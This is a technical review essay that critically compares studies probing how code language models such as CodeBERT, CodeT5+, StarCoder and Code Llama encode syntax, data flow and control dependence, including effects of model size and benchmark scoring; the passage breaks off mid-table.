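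The data-flow test overstates the accuracy of all these models. Every model is least accurate on pairs without an edge, at between 45% and 75%, and the test has twice as many pairs with an edge as without. In real programs, pairs without an edge are more common. CodeBERT at layer 5 correctly classifies about 70% of the pairs without an edge and about 95% of those with one. If one pair in ten had an edge, roughly three quarters of the edges it predicted would be false. This is a good argument for the study's broader claim that code models know less than earlier results suggested, and it applies to the small encoders too.

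The finding about keywords and identifiers also varies across models. When the second token must be an identifier, the tree-distance score falls by 9 points for GraphCodeBERT and 11 for CodeT5, but by only 5 for CodeGen2 and not at all for the 2B decoder. The large decoders start from a lower score, so this is hardly a success, but their deficit is not concentrated in pairs that mix keywords and identifiers. On siblings, GraphCodeBERT does as well with identifiers as with tokens in general. It recognizes nearly 90% of these pairs correctly, so it does encode the relation, even if its attention weights don't show it.

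The tables include no baseline, such as a randomly initialized model or the input vectors alone, so it is hard to tell how much of any score comes from the model. A keyword alone gives some clue to the answer. For example, the name after `return` is often two steps away from it. The researchers also split the data by pair instead of by function. They took 6,500 tree-distance pairs from 160 functions, about 40 per function, so pairs in the test set can share a token with pairs in the clusters. This may raise every model's score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

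The tables also appear to contain several errors. CodeT5+ 770M and 2B have identical last-layer data-flow results, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, since their middle layers differ clearly on pairs without an edge (0.74 against 0.63). In the appendix, the 2B decoder has the same five accuracies at layers 16 and 32 for tree distance with identifiers. PLBART's attention weights add up to 150%, probably because someone typed 74.27 instead of 24.27. None of this affects the large gaps in tree distance between GraphCodeBERT and the decoders, but it is a reason not to base an argument on the last-layer data-flow result for CodeT5+ 2B.

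### Do extra clusters show a non-linear encoding?

Anand and colleagues also count the clusters. According to Zhou and Srikumar, a linear classifier can separate the training examples if there is exactly one cluster per label, but extra clusters require a non-linear classifier. The tree-distance test with any second token produced 9 to 15 clusters for five labels, so Anand and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode these relations non-linearly.

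The number of clusters is a fragile measure because a few points can increase it. GraphCodeBERT's last layer has four clusters for the two sibling labels, but two of them contain 98% of the pairs and another contains a single pair. Zhou and Srikumar warn that clusters of one or two points may be noise. In their most extreme case, RoBERTa-large had 1,487 clusters for 17 parts of speech, although a linear classifier could label 99.97% of the training words correctly. Their algorithm also merges clusters greedily, so it may not find the smallest possible number.

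Having as many clusters as labels also proves little. When the second token is an identifier, tree distance produces exactly five clusters at the tested middle layers of CodeGen2, both halves of CodeT5+ 2B and CodeT5+ 770M. By the study's criterion, these models encode the supposedly missing relation linearly, but the CodeT5+ 2B decoder gets only 51% of the test pairs right.

The number of dimensions may explain this. Each distance has about 1,040 training pairs, so separating any two distances involves about 2,080 points. Zhou and Srikumar join the two hidden states end to end in their own tasks on pairs, and doing the same with the 2B decoder gives vectors with 5,120 entries. With more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can usually separate even a random labelling, unless the points are closely related. Pairs that share a token are closely related, which could be why the test with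 any second token, drawn from fewer functions, has more clusters. The cluster counts therefore cannot show whether an encoding is linear. Linear probes trained on large decoders are a more direct test, and they have recovered types.

### Size, architecture and training

Even where the large models clearly score lower, the study does not isolate size as the cause. The "2B" in CodeT5+ 2B is particularly misleading. Wang and colleagues combined an encoder initialized from CodeGen 350M with a 2.7B CodeGen decoder, most of whose parameters they froze. The code released with the study, stg-tud's *code-LLM-critical-evaluation*, treats the two halves as separate models, so the CodeT5+ 2B entry not labeled "decoder" covers only an encoder with about 350 million parameters. The encoder of CodeT5+ 770M is about as large, since that model's total also includes a decoder of the same depth. The 2B encoder's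 lower scores must therefore come from something other than size, such as its initial parameters.

The two remaining models are both large decoders. The larger one, CodeGen2, scores much higher than the 2B decoder on tree distance and about the same or slightly higher on the other tasks. The two also differ in training, since the 2B decoder learned only next-token prediction, while CodeGen2 also learned to recover hidden spans. But if size alone lowered the scores, CodeGen2 would be expected to score below the 2B decoder.

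The study comes closest to testing size when it compares CodeT5+ 220M with CodeT5+ 770M, which Wang and colleagues trained from scratch with the same objectives and data. The larger model scores 0.6 to 3.5 points higher in all five columns of the table. Most of these differences are too small to count as an improvement, but they show no decline. Both models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the comparison cannot show what happens at 7 or 15 billion.

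Training can make a bigger difference than tripling the size. A variant of CodeT5+ 220M with extra training on pairs of code and text scores 68.5% on siblings with identifiers at layer 5, compared with 82.0% for the original, although both have the same number of parameters. A version of CodeT5 fine-tuned to summarize code has a tree-distance score of 66% at layer 5, compared with 72% for the original. One of the researchers' findings is that fine-tuned models encode these relations less well. A lower score in a large model could therefore come from its training objective.

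Decoders are also at a disadvantage because they cannot read ahead. When a decoder reaches `x` on line 4 of `running_max`, it has read `if x` but not `> best`. If a colon came next, `x` would be two steps from `if` in the tree, but the comparison adds a level and makes the distance three. An encoder can include this in its hidden state for `x`, but a decoder can only predict it. This affects data flow less, because most of the code that determines an edge has appeared by the time the decoder reaches the later of the two variables. This could explain why CodeGen2 nearly matches CodeT5 on data flow but not on tree distance.

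The attention mask may not be the only cause of the gap between large decoders and small encoders. *CodeGen2* reports fine-tuning 1B models to detect defective code. An ordinary decoder reached 63.5% accuracy, and a version that could read the first part of its input in both directions reached 64.0%. The paper concludes that neither could replace a much smaller encoder such as CodeBERT. This fits the view that a large generative model need not have better representations for analysing code, although the paper gives no CodeBERT score alongside its own. The mask should also matter less here than in tests on pairs of tokens, because the classifier could use the hidden state of the last token, which draws on the whole function even in a decoder.

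The choice of functions may also favour the small models. Anand and colleagues picked CodeSearchNet because most of the models had trained on it, which reduces the mismatch between training and test data. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT trained on CodeSearchNet, but CodeGen2 trained on The Stack, a much broader collection of source files. Short functions without comments or surrounding code are typical input for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT but not for CodeGen2.

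### Memorisation as an explanation

Anand and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on memorisation, which could explain why they write better code even if they represent less of its structure. A model with billions of parameters can store many code fragments and reproduce whichever one fits, which reduces the pressure to represent how the tokens in a new program relate. Language models do memorise more of their training data as they grow, and some larger models do worse than smaller ones on Python code in which two built-in names have been swapped, as one would expect if they relied on familiar patterns.

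The study does not test this explanation, however, because it never measures what any of the models memorised. A direct test would compare functions from a model's training data with similar functions outside it, and check whether structure is harder to recover from those in the training data. The CodeSearchNet functions do not allow that comparison without further work. They come from public GitHub repositories, and Wang and colleagues note that developers of models like CodeGen typically train on most of GitHub without removing the code used in later tests. The large models may therefore have been trained on some of the 3,000 functions but not others, and the published scores do not separate the two groups.

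A large model may also have room for both memorised code and program structure, and encoding that a variable holds a list can help it select which stored fragment to use. Scores stay steady from CodeT5+ 220M to 770M, which gives no sign that either is displacing the other, at least at that size. The decoders' lack of access to later code is a simpler explanation for part of their deficit, because it requires no assumption about what they have stored.

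## The view that decoders hold the structure in a form harder to read

Anand and colleagues took low probe scores as a sign that large models encode less structure. Ma and colleagues also found no clear advantage for large models, but they suspect that these models have learned the structure of programs and hold it in a form that is hard to read with a probe. A low score fits either explanation, so interpreting it depends on the details of the experiment.

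The first version of the study, *Are Code Pre-trained Models Powerful to Learn Code Syntax and Semantics?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022), covered only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT and listed the lack of decoders as a limitation. By April 2024, Ma and colleagues had added UniXcoder, CodeT5's encoder and three models they class as large: StarCoder, Code Llama 7B and CodeT5+ 770M. Because CodeT5+ is an encoder-decoder, they could also compare the encoder and decoder of a single model.

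### The probe and the four tasks

The programs come from Java250, a collection of 75,000 Java programs, and POJ-104, which has about 52,000 in C and C++. A parser built the syntax trees, and the program analyser Joern extracted control flow and dependences. Ma and colleagues probed the small models on both collections but the large ones only on Java250. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

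The probe follows a design called edge probing, first used on English text. It compresses a span of code, such as a statement, into one vector v by taking a weighted average of the hidden states of its k tokens:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i h_i, \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(w \cdot h_1, \dots, w \cdot h_k)$$

The probe learns the vector w, so it can give most of the weight to the most informative token in the span. An MLP then predicts the label from v, or from two such vectors if the task concerns a pair of spans.

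The first task, syntax node pairs, asks whether two tokens belong to the same statement. Ma and colleagues split the AST into subtrees T, one per statement, and label two nodes as follows:

$$y(n_0, n_1) = \begin{cases} 1 & n_0 \in T_i,\ n_1 \in T_i \\ 0 & n_0 \in T_i,\ n_1 \in T_j,\ i \neq j \end{cases}$$

In `running_max`, `best` and `xs` on line 2 are a positive pair, while `best` on line 2 and `x` on line 5 are a negative pair. Tokens in the same statement are usually close together, and according to the 2022 version, position alone solves part of the task.

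Ma and colleagues chose this task over tree distance because they found a case where distances between CodeBERT's hidden states did not match distances in the tree. In one small function, the variables `a` and `b` in an `if` condition were two steps apart in the tree, while the `a` in the condition was four steps from another `a` in the return statement. Yet the hidden states of `a` and `b` were further apart (85.45) than those of the two `a`s (65.78). This is a fair objection to raw distances but a weaker one to the structural probe of Wan and colleagues, which learns a projection before measuring distance. The example also shows that a variable's name can outweigh its place in the tree even in a small encoder.

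Token syntax tagging is the task of identifying a single token's role, from 36 possible roles for Java and 33 for C and C++. An opening bracket after `if`, for example, has a different label from one that opens a list of arguments.

The third task, semantic relation prediction, asks whether an edge runs from one statement to another. Here g is the control flow graph, the control dependence graph or the data dependence graph, and each node N is a statement:

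$$y(s_0, s_1) = \begin{cases} 1 & s_0 \in N_i,\ s_1 \in N_j,\ N_i \xrightarrow{g} N_j \\ 0 & s_0 \in N_i,\ s_1 \in N_j,\ \text{no such edge} \end{cases}$$

The last task, semantic propagation, drops the requirement of a direct edge and asks only whether both statements appear in the graph:

$$y(s_0, s_1) = \begin{cases} 1 & N_i \in g,\ N_j \in g \\ 0 & N_i \in g,\ N_j \notin g \end{cases}$$

Ma and colleagues used this task for control and data dependence and treated it as a test of long-range dependence. But the first statement is always in the graph, so the label depends only on the second. A probe could score well by recognising the kinds of statement that tend to fall outside the graph, without relating the two statements.

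### Scores by task

Ma and colleagues plot most of their scores as curves without giving the numbers, so the table shows the lowest and highest labels on the vertical axes for Java. These labels approximate the ranges of MCC across models and layers, but some scores will lie slightly outside them.

| Task | Four small models | Three large models |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax node pairs | 70–90% | 70–90% |
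| Token syntax tagging | 60–80% | 15–30% |
| Control dependence | 75–80% | 75–85% |
| Data dependence | 64–68% | 55–70% |
| Control flow | 35–45% | 30–50% |
| Propagation, control dependence | 85–90% | 82.5–90% |
| Propagation, data dependence | 85–95% | 90–96% |

The two groups perform similarly except on tagging. The plot axes for the large models extend slightly higher on all three semantic relations, and also lower on two of them. This suggests that the large models at their best layers are about level with the small ones, perhaps a few points ahead, although the highest curve could belong to CodeT5+'s encoder rather than a decoder. Whatever makes structure harder to read in large models therefore does not apply at every layer.

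The tagging scores are puzzling. Ma and colleagues comment only that the large models have no obvious advantage on syntax, but their charts show much lower scores for the large models than for the small ones. MCC falls from 60–80% to 15–30%, and macro-F1 from 20–60% to 10–20%. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that large models do worse on a syntax task than on any of the semantic ones.

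Neither the attention mask nor the width of the models can explain this. CodeT5+'s encoder attends in both directions and has a hidden width of 1,024, only a third more than CodeT5's 768, yet it scores as low as the two decoders. The gap also exists at layer 0, the input vectors, where no token has yet attended to any other. Judging by the axes, the small models stay above about 40% there, while the large ones stay below 35%. An input vector identifies its token, which alone reveals a good deal about the token's role, since a token such as `=` can have only a few roles.

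StarCoder's input vectors also identify their tokens, so the probe must have failed to use information that was there. The probe could have trained badly, or the labels could have been misaligned with the larger models' tokens. Since the fault seems to lie in the test, the tagging scores are poor evidence about how decoders store syntax.

Among the semantic relations, all the models do best on control dependence, less well on data dependence and worst on control flow. Ma and colleagues attribute the low control flow scores to language models' poor handling of execution, since the graph approximates the order of execution. Control dependence may also be easier because it is closer to syntax. In `running_max` it follows the indentation exactly, with line 4 nested in line 3 and line 5 in line 4. Unless a program has early exits such as `break`, a probe that can detect nesting can also identify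 most control dependences.

Data dependence is harder to guess, although matching variable names helps somewhat. Control flow offers fewer clues, since lines 5 and 6 are adjacent but have no edge between them, while line 5 has an edge back to line 3. The order of the three relations may therefore reflect how easily each can be guessed from layout and names as much as which kind of meaning the models have learned.

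### Scores by layer

On syntax node pairs, the small models do best between layers 2 and 4 and the large ones at layers 4 and 5. These layers are at very different relative depths, since layer 4 is a third of the way through CodeBERT but only a tenth of the way through StarCoder. Tagging scores generally rise with depth, and CodeT5's encoder peaks around layer 10 of 12.

On the semantic tasks, the large models again do best in their shallow layers. StarCoder's scores on the three relations fall sharply in its deep layers, more than Code Llama's or CodeT5+'s. CodeT5's small encoder shows the opposite pattern and leads on control and data dependence in its last few layers.

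These layer patterns are unlikely to be noise. The 2022 version ranked the layers of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT by MCC on each task and compared the rankings. On Java, the rank correlation was 0.96 for syntax node pairs, 0.92 for data dependence and 0.99 for a separate task on variable types, but only 0.52 for control flow.

UniXcoder helps narrow down why scores fall in deep layers. It has the same size, depth and width as CodeBERT, but after layer 7 its scores fall below those of the other small models on tagging and all the semantic tasks. Anand and colleagues saw a similar fall on tree distance. Ma and colleagues suspect the cause is UniXcoder's training, which teaches it to predict the next token as well as recover masked ones. The late layers of such a model have to prepare to predict the next token, which may leave less room for information about the current one. This objective, rather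 than size, could also explain StarCoder's fall. But Code Llama was also trained to predict the next token and its scores fall less, so the objective cannot be the whole explanation.

### What a decoder cannot know yet

The attention mask is one cause of low scores in decoders. Suppose a decoder has just reached `best` on line 5 of `running_max`. The next token could be `+=`, which uses the old value and gives line 5 a data dependence on line 2, or `=`, which overwrites the old value and creates no such dependence. The two programs are the same up to this point, so the decoder's hidden state for `best` is the same in both, and no probe can distinguish the two programs at that token, at any layer or model size. An encoder's hidden state for the same `best` can include information from the `=` and the `x` that follow.

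This information is absent from the decoder's hidden state at `best`, rather than present in a form that is harder to read. The hidden state for the last token on the line can reflect it, because by then the decoder has processed the whole assignment.

How much the mask lowers a score thus depends on which tokens the probe uses. In the semantic tasks, Ma and colleagues' probe covers whole statements, including their last tokens. The hidden states of the later statement in a pair can also include information from all of the earlier one. When the probe predicts whether line 6 can run directly after line 3, the decoder has already processed the entire loop. The mask should therefore lower scores only slightly in these tasks, which fits the nearly equal scores of the two groups.

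In Anand and colleagues' single-token tests, however, an encoder's lead reflects differences both in what the models have learned and in how much of the code each had processed.

Researchers could separate the effect of reading order from other causes of the encoder's lead. UniXcoder can run as an encoder or as a decoder with the same parameters, so probing it in both modes would estimate how much the causal mask lowers probing performance. For a model like StarCoder, they could supply the same program twice and probe only the second copy, whose tokens can all attend to the complete first copy. If the encoder's lead disappeared, it would have come from reading order.

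### The two halves of CodeT5+

CodeT5+ appears to offer a cleaner comparison, since its encoder and decoder have the same depth and width and were trained on the same data. Its scores on the semantic relations drop between layer 24, the last in the encoder, and layer 25, the first in the decoder, and the drop is sharper on semantic propagation. Ma and colleagues suggest that the decoder is worse at long dependencies because it cannot see later tokens. Scores on tagging also drop sharply between these layers, but soon recover in later layers.

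The drop from layer 24 to layer 25 is less informative than it looks, because layer 25 is the first layer of the decoder, which starts again from the input vectors of its own tokens. The comparison therefore sets the encoder's most processed hidden states against the decoder's least processed ones. Comparing layer 25 with layer 1 would be fairer. Each decoder layer can also attend to the encoder's output, so if both halves received the same program, the decoder could use information about later code. The quick recovery on tagging is what one would expect if the decoder needs a few layers to collect this information.

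Ma and colleagues also compared the attention heads. For each statement, they divided the other tokens into related and unrelated ones, then used a paired t-test to check whether a head gave more weight to the related tokens. The counts below show how many heads passed at p < 0.01 on Java and on C/C++.

| Model | Heads | Control dependence | Control flow | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 144 | 65 / 93 | 129 / 141 | 133 / 115 |
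| CodeT5's encoder | 144 | 77 / 91 | 130 / 128 | 111 / 120 |
| CodeT5+ encoder | 384 | 199 / 252 | 315 / 319 | 247 / 208 |
| CodeT5+ decoder | 384 | 0 / 0 | 371 / 340 | 318 / 146 |
| Code Llama 7B | 1,024 | 0 / 0 | 423 / 830 | 100 / 977 |
| StarCoder | 1,920 | 0 / 0 | 1,372 / 1,844 | 1,253 / 1,892 |

Code Llama has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. Ma and colleagues give the number as 960, which can't be right because 977 heads passed the data dependence test.

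Roughly half to two thirds of the heads in CodeT5+'s encoder pass the test for control dependence, as in the small encoders. None of the heads in its decoder pass, as in StarCoder and Code Llama. So the difference follows architecture rather than size. Ma and colleagues propose that an encoder needs the logical structure of the whole program, while a decoder can concentrate on local information to predict the next token.

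But a count of exactly zero is suspicious. The three decoders have 3,328 heads. If those heads gave related and unrelated tokens similar weights, about one in a hundred would pass by chance, or some 33 for each language. Something must be keeping the weights on control-dependent tokens below the average, and the mask is an obvious candidate. A condition comes before the statements it controls. If the test measures attention from the condition to those statements, the mask sets every relevant weight in a decoder to zero and no head can pass. The same mask applies to control flow and data dependence, where many decoder heads pass, so this explanation works only if the test measured attention in the other direction for those relations.

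The head counts are also weak evidence of what the hidden states contain. No decoder head passes on control dependence, yet it is the relation that probes recover best from the large models. The counts are unstable too, with only 100 of Code Llama's heads passing on data dependence in Java, against 977 in C/C++. Ma and colleagues tested the large models' heads on a random sample of 100 inputs, and the small models' heads on more than 10,000.

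### Depth, width and pooling

Depth affects any comparison that uses a fixed layer. If structure is easiest to read around layer 4 or 5, StarCoder has about 35 later layers that can transform it, while CodeBERT has seven or eight. Anand and colleagues took their main results from last layers only, which puts deep models at a disadvantage.

Some evidence from English suggests that an early peak goes with size rather than with the attention mask. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) measured how well a probe recovers a sentence's grammatical tree at successive depths in several models. Recovery peaked about three fifths of the way through both BERT, a 12-layer encoder, and GPT-2, a 12-layer decoder. It peaked just over a quarter of the way through GPT-J, a decoder with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. GPT-J also differs from GPT-2 in other ways, including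 how it encodes position, so size is only one possible explanation.

Ma and colleagues suggest that syntax becomes difficult to observe because the "representation space dimension is too large and covers too much information". This is plausible in principle, since Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado's probe also did worse with too many dimensions, and StarCoder's hidden states are eight times as wide as CodeBERT's.

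However, StarCoder's hidden states have 6,144 dimensions at every layer. The probe recovers semantic relations well from the shallow layers and poorly from the deep ones, so width alone cannot cause the drop in probe performance. Width could still contribute if the deep layers fill those dimensions with other information. Projecting every model's hidden states down to the same number of dimensions before probing would show how much width matters.

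Pooling, the way a probe combines several tokens into one vector, also affects encoders and decoders differently. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices for decoders, reading the last token or averaging over all the tokens of the model's response. In a decoder, the last token has attended to everything before it, while an average mixes it with early tokens that have attended to very little. Averaging loses less in an encoder, where every token has attended to the whole text. Ma and colleagues' learned weights are a reasonable compromise because the probe can learn which tokens are useful in each model. Their scores are not directly comparable with those from studies that pool in other ways.

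### Evidence for structure that is present but hidden

Ma and colleagues argue that large models know more than the probes show. They write that because the models have emergent abilities, "we can think LLMs have learned the three code semantics". StarCoder does write code that CodeBERT cannot, but Anand and colleagues explain the same contrast between good output and low probe scores as memorisation. Both explanations assume good output, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

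In a loose sense, the structure is always present, because a decoder's input vectors contain the tokens in order and a parser can work out the syntax tree from those. The claim is interesting only if the hidden states make the structure easier to recover than the raw tokens do. To support it, a researcher would need to find a second method that recovers the structure from the same hidden states when the ordinary probe fails, and show that this method is not solving the task on its own.

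Other papers offer broadly similar evidence. In "John promised Mary to leave", the person leaving is John, although Mary is nearer to the verb. When a model gets such a sentence wrong, it may never have encoded who is leaving, or it may have encoded it and failed to use it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) distinguishes these cases by comparing the model's answer with a probe's prediction and with the result of applying the model's own output step to its intermediate hidden states. For code, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that when a model gave the wrong value for a Python variable, a probe recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would.

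In both of these studies, the probe finds information that does not reach the model's output. Ma and colleagues' view instead requires information that the model can use but the probe cannot find. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that what an external probe can recover is not necessarily what the rest of the model can decode.

The best support for Ma and colleagues' view is a result they mention only in passing. On syntax node pairs, the scores of StarCoder and Code Llama decline after layers 4 and 5 but rise considerably in the last layer. Each layer computes only from the previous layer's hidden states, so the information the probe recovers in the last layer must have been present in the layers where the probe did badly, either in the same tokens or in earlier ones.

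More recent models show a similar dip. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) used a probe to predict AST nodes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Accuracy was high in the early layers of both models, then fell to a minimum at about layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen. The paper interprets the dip as a sign that the middle layers convert code into a form shared between programming languages, which later layers convert back into the syntax of one language. If so, syntax is hard to read from the middle layers because they represent the code more abstractly.

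The rise in StarCoder and Code Llama could simply be an effect of scaling. In the standard Hugging Face software for both models, the hidden states of the last layer are normalised, meaning rescaled to a common size, but those of the earlier layers are not. An MLP often trains better on normalised inputs. CodeBERT normalises its hidden states after every layer, so scaling could explain part of the difference between it and the decoders, although CodeT5's encoder, like the decoders, does not do this and still scores well. Normalising every layer in the same way before training the probe would be an easy check.

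A baseline with random weights would help even more. The 2022 version compared CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with copies whose weights were random. On syntax node pairs, training improved the input vectors by only about 3 to 6 percentage points, so most of the score at that layer came from position and from the probe itself. On tagging, the trained input vectors did 5 to 10 points worse than the random ones. The 2024 charts include no such baseline for the large models, and no control task with random labels. A StarCoder with random weights has the same width, depth and mask as the real one, so its scores would show how much of each real score comes from those features. Training larger probes on the deep layers of both models would then test the claim directly. If the real model's scores rose back to the level of layer 5 while the random model's stayed low, the deep layers would contain structure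 that the smaller probes had missed.

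## The view that scale improves syntax more than semantics

Low probe scores are ambiguous, so another approach is to ask the model for the structure directly. Wei Ma, who led the probing study of StarCoder and Code Llama, also led a broad study of this kind, *Exploring Code Analysis* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It has since grown to cover 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The study concludes that models are good at syntax, fair at static semantics and poor at reasoning about what a program does when it runs, and that larger models improve most on syntax. The ranking describes the older models in the study fairly well. The claim about size is much weaker, because on the only pair of syntax and semantics tasks that use the same programs, most of the gap between the two scores disappears with the larger model.

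### Tasks, prompts and pass marks

The study has nine tasks and 3,124 samples from 291 programs in C, Java, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts.

- **Syntax:** write out a program's AST, or find the expressions in a contract that match a given formula.
- **Static semantics:** draw the CFG, draw the call graph (which function calls which), decide whether one variable depends on another, decide whether outside input can reach a variable (taint analysis), or list the variables a pointer may point to.
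- **Dynamic reasoning:** decide whether a small edit changes what a program does, or explain why a test passes on some runs and fails on others.

Most prompts assign the model a role. For Python ASTs, the role is AST parser, and the prompt specifies a JSON tree whose nodes have only a type, a value and children. Ma, Lin and colleagues drafted each prompt, used GPT-4 to suggest variants and kept whichever version worked best on a pilot set.

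A model's tree rarely matches a parser's node for node. The parser may write `if_statement` where the model writes `IfStatement`, and a parser's tree typically has seven or eight levels while a model's has three or four. The automatic check therefore computes three error scores from 0 to 1. A tree passes if it scores at most 0.30 for missing kinds of statement, 0.35 for missing keywords and 0.45 for wrong structure, with slightly looser limits for C. A CFG passes if it scores at most 0.40 for redundant jumps, 0.25 for invented ones and 0.45 for errors in its overall shape.

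A pass therefore means the output is roughly right. Models do much worse when they must match an exact output format, as in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025), which reports poor AST scores.

Two experts also judged the ASTs, CFGs and call graphs produced by six models, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed on 94% to 98% of outputs. Their verdicts matched the automatic check on 80% of ASTs, 78% of CFGs and 70% of call graphs. The automatic check passed 49 of the 75 ASTs from Code Llama 13B, the weakest model, while the experts passed 37. For Code Llama 70B, the automatic check passed 57 and the experts passed 62. The benefit of size therefore looks smaller under the automatic check than under the experts' judgment.

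### Larger and smaller models of the same family

Code Llama provides the cleanest comparison, since Meta has published the sizes of its models.

| Task | Level | Code Llama 13B | Code Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, automatic check | syntax | 65.3% | 76.0% |
| AST, experts | syntax | 49.3% | 82.7% |
| Expression matching | syntax | 0 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| CFG, automatic check | static | 48.0% | 80.0% |
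| CFG, experts | static | 21.3% | 76.0% |
| Data dependence, F1 | static | 0.659 | 0.669 |
| Taint analysis, F1 | static | 0.616 | 0.655 |
| Pointer analysis, overlap | static | 0.136 | 0.276 |
| Equivalent programs, no examples | dynamic | 0.500 | 0.533 |

The overlap score for pointers is the number of variables that the predicted and correct sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for a perfect answer.

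OpenAI has not published the sizes of its GPT-5 models, but presumably they grow from nano to mini to the full model.

| Task | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, automatic check | 76.0% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| Expression matching | 30 of 32 | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Data dependence, F1 | 0.846 | 0.826 | 0.700 |
| Taint analysis, F1 | 0.761 | 0.592 | 0.545 |
| Equivalent programs, no examples | 0.875 | 0.885 | 0.885 |

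The GPT-5 family appears at first to support the view strongly. Its AST scores rise steadily with size, while its scores on data dependence and taint analysis fall. Ma, Lin and colleagues report that a larger model usually gains 10–15% on syntax, 5–10% on static semantics and almost nothing on dynamic reasoning. They find the same order of difficulty across model families and sizes, which they say suggests "fundamental rather than transient limitations".

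Those summary figures don't fit their own tables well. From Code Llama 13B to 70B, the CFG pass rate rises by 32 percentage points on the automatic check and 55 in the expert assessment. The AST pass rate rises by 11 and 33 points respectively. The pointer score doubles but remains low. Their other example of scaling is the step from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, which raises the score for recognising equivalent programs from 0.495 to 0.885. That is a poor test of size because GPT-5 is also a later generation with different training.

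### Syntax and control flow on the same programs

Syntax and semantics are hard to rank against each other when the tasks use different code. Ma, Lin and colleagues wrote the 75 programs for the AST task, averaging 14 lines each, to cover basic constructs such as loops and structures. The questions about data dependence come from 38 real projects with about 100,000 lines of code. A model could score lower on those questions because the code is harder, even if it handled syntax and semantics equally well.

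The CFG and AST tasks use the same 75 programs, so comparing them is much fairer. The experts' pass rates were as follows.

| Model | AST | CFG | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 49.3% | 21.3% | 28.0 |
| Code Llama 70B | 82.7% | 76.0% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.3% | 68.0% | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7% | 96.0% | −1.3 |
| GPT-5-codex | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0 |

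The gap is large in the weakest model and absent in the two strongest. This is partly a ceiling effect, since two scores near 100% cannot be far apart. The scores are also coarse, because a single program changes them by 1.3 points. But Code Llama 70B scores well below the ceiling, and its gap is only a quarter of the 13B model's. On this evidence, scale improves control flow more than syntax.

This result covers only short programs, where parsing the code gives a model much of what it needs to draw the CFG. The same may not be true of data dependence.

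### Why the data dependence scores are hard to interpret

Ma, Lin and colleagues describe their data dependence and taint samples as balanced within each project. If half of the pairs have a dependence, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. Code Llama's scores of 0.659 and 0.669 are almost the same. They are not evidence that either model can recognise data dependence in this test, so they cannot be used to judge whether size helps.

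GPT-5's 0.700 is also close to this baseline, but it may reflect different behaviour. A model that answers "yes" only when it is certain, finds 55% of the real dependences and makes no false claims would have an F1 of 0.71, yet 77.5% of its answers would be correct, compared with 50% for the model that always says "yes". The scoring also counts "unknown" as "no", which further lowers the F1 of a cautious model. A larger model could therefore be better than a smaller one at distinguishing real dependences from false ones and still have a lower F1, because it answers "yes" less readily. Precision and recall for each GPT-5 model would show whether this happened.

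F1 on data dependence also varies far more between projects than between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5. It ranges from about 0 to 1 across projects, and scores are lower on Solidity contracts that call one another than on Java libraries full of simple functions.

### Recognising equivalent programs

According to the abstract of *Exploring Code Analysis*, models score below 70% on dynamic reasoning, but several exceed 90% on one of the two dynamic tasks. That task uses mutants, which are copies of a program with one small edit. The model must decide whether a mutant is equivalent, meaning that it behaves the same as the original on every input. In `running_max`, changing `>` to `>=` on line 4 makes an equivalent mutant for a list of integers, because replacing the maximum with an equal number has no effect, while changing `>` to `<` makes a mutant that is not equivalent.

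The test has 100 equivalent and 100 non-equivalent mutants, so guessing scores about 0.5. Without worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.925 and o4-mini 0.920, while Code Llama 13B scores 0.500 and 70B 0.533. (The published table calls these F1 scores, but most are multiples of 0.005, as accuracies on 200 pairs would be.)

Size doesn't explain the difference. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, scores 0.875, while DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion, scores 0.505. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Most of the high scorers are reasoning models, and most of the models near 0.5 are not.

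One exception is the early reasoning model o1-mini, which scores only 0.645, although its result depends heavily on the prompt. In a separate comparison with worked examples, giving it a role raised its accuracy by 25.5 points, and asking it to reason step by step raised it by 23. The same request lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 6.5 points, perhaps because that model already reasons step by step. Changing the prompt can thus change a score much more than increasing Code Llama from 13 to 70 billion parameters did.

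The other dynamic task is much harder for every model. Given a flaky test, which passes on some runs and fails on others, the model must choose the cause from 13 categories such as timing, randomness or network problems. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, is right 43% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Models too often choose waiting for an asynchronous operation as the cause, apparently because of words such as `async` and `thread`. The scores are imprecise, with only five tests per category, but they are evidence of a real limitation. Diagnosing a flaky test is also quite different from judging whether two short programs are equivalent, so an average over both tasks would mean little.

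### Control and data dependence in earlier code models

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models*, asked models to list every pair of statements with a control or data dependence. The programs were the models' own solutions to 164 programming problems, which reduces the risk that unfamiliar code lowers the scores. The correct answers came from the program analyser Joern. Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall.

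| Model | Control, Java | Data, Java | Control, Python | Data, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 25% / 24% | 2% / 1% | 44% / 42% | 1% / 1% |
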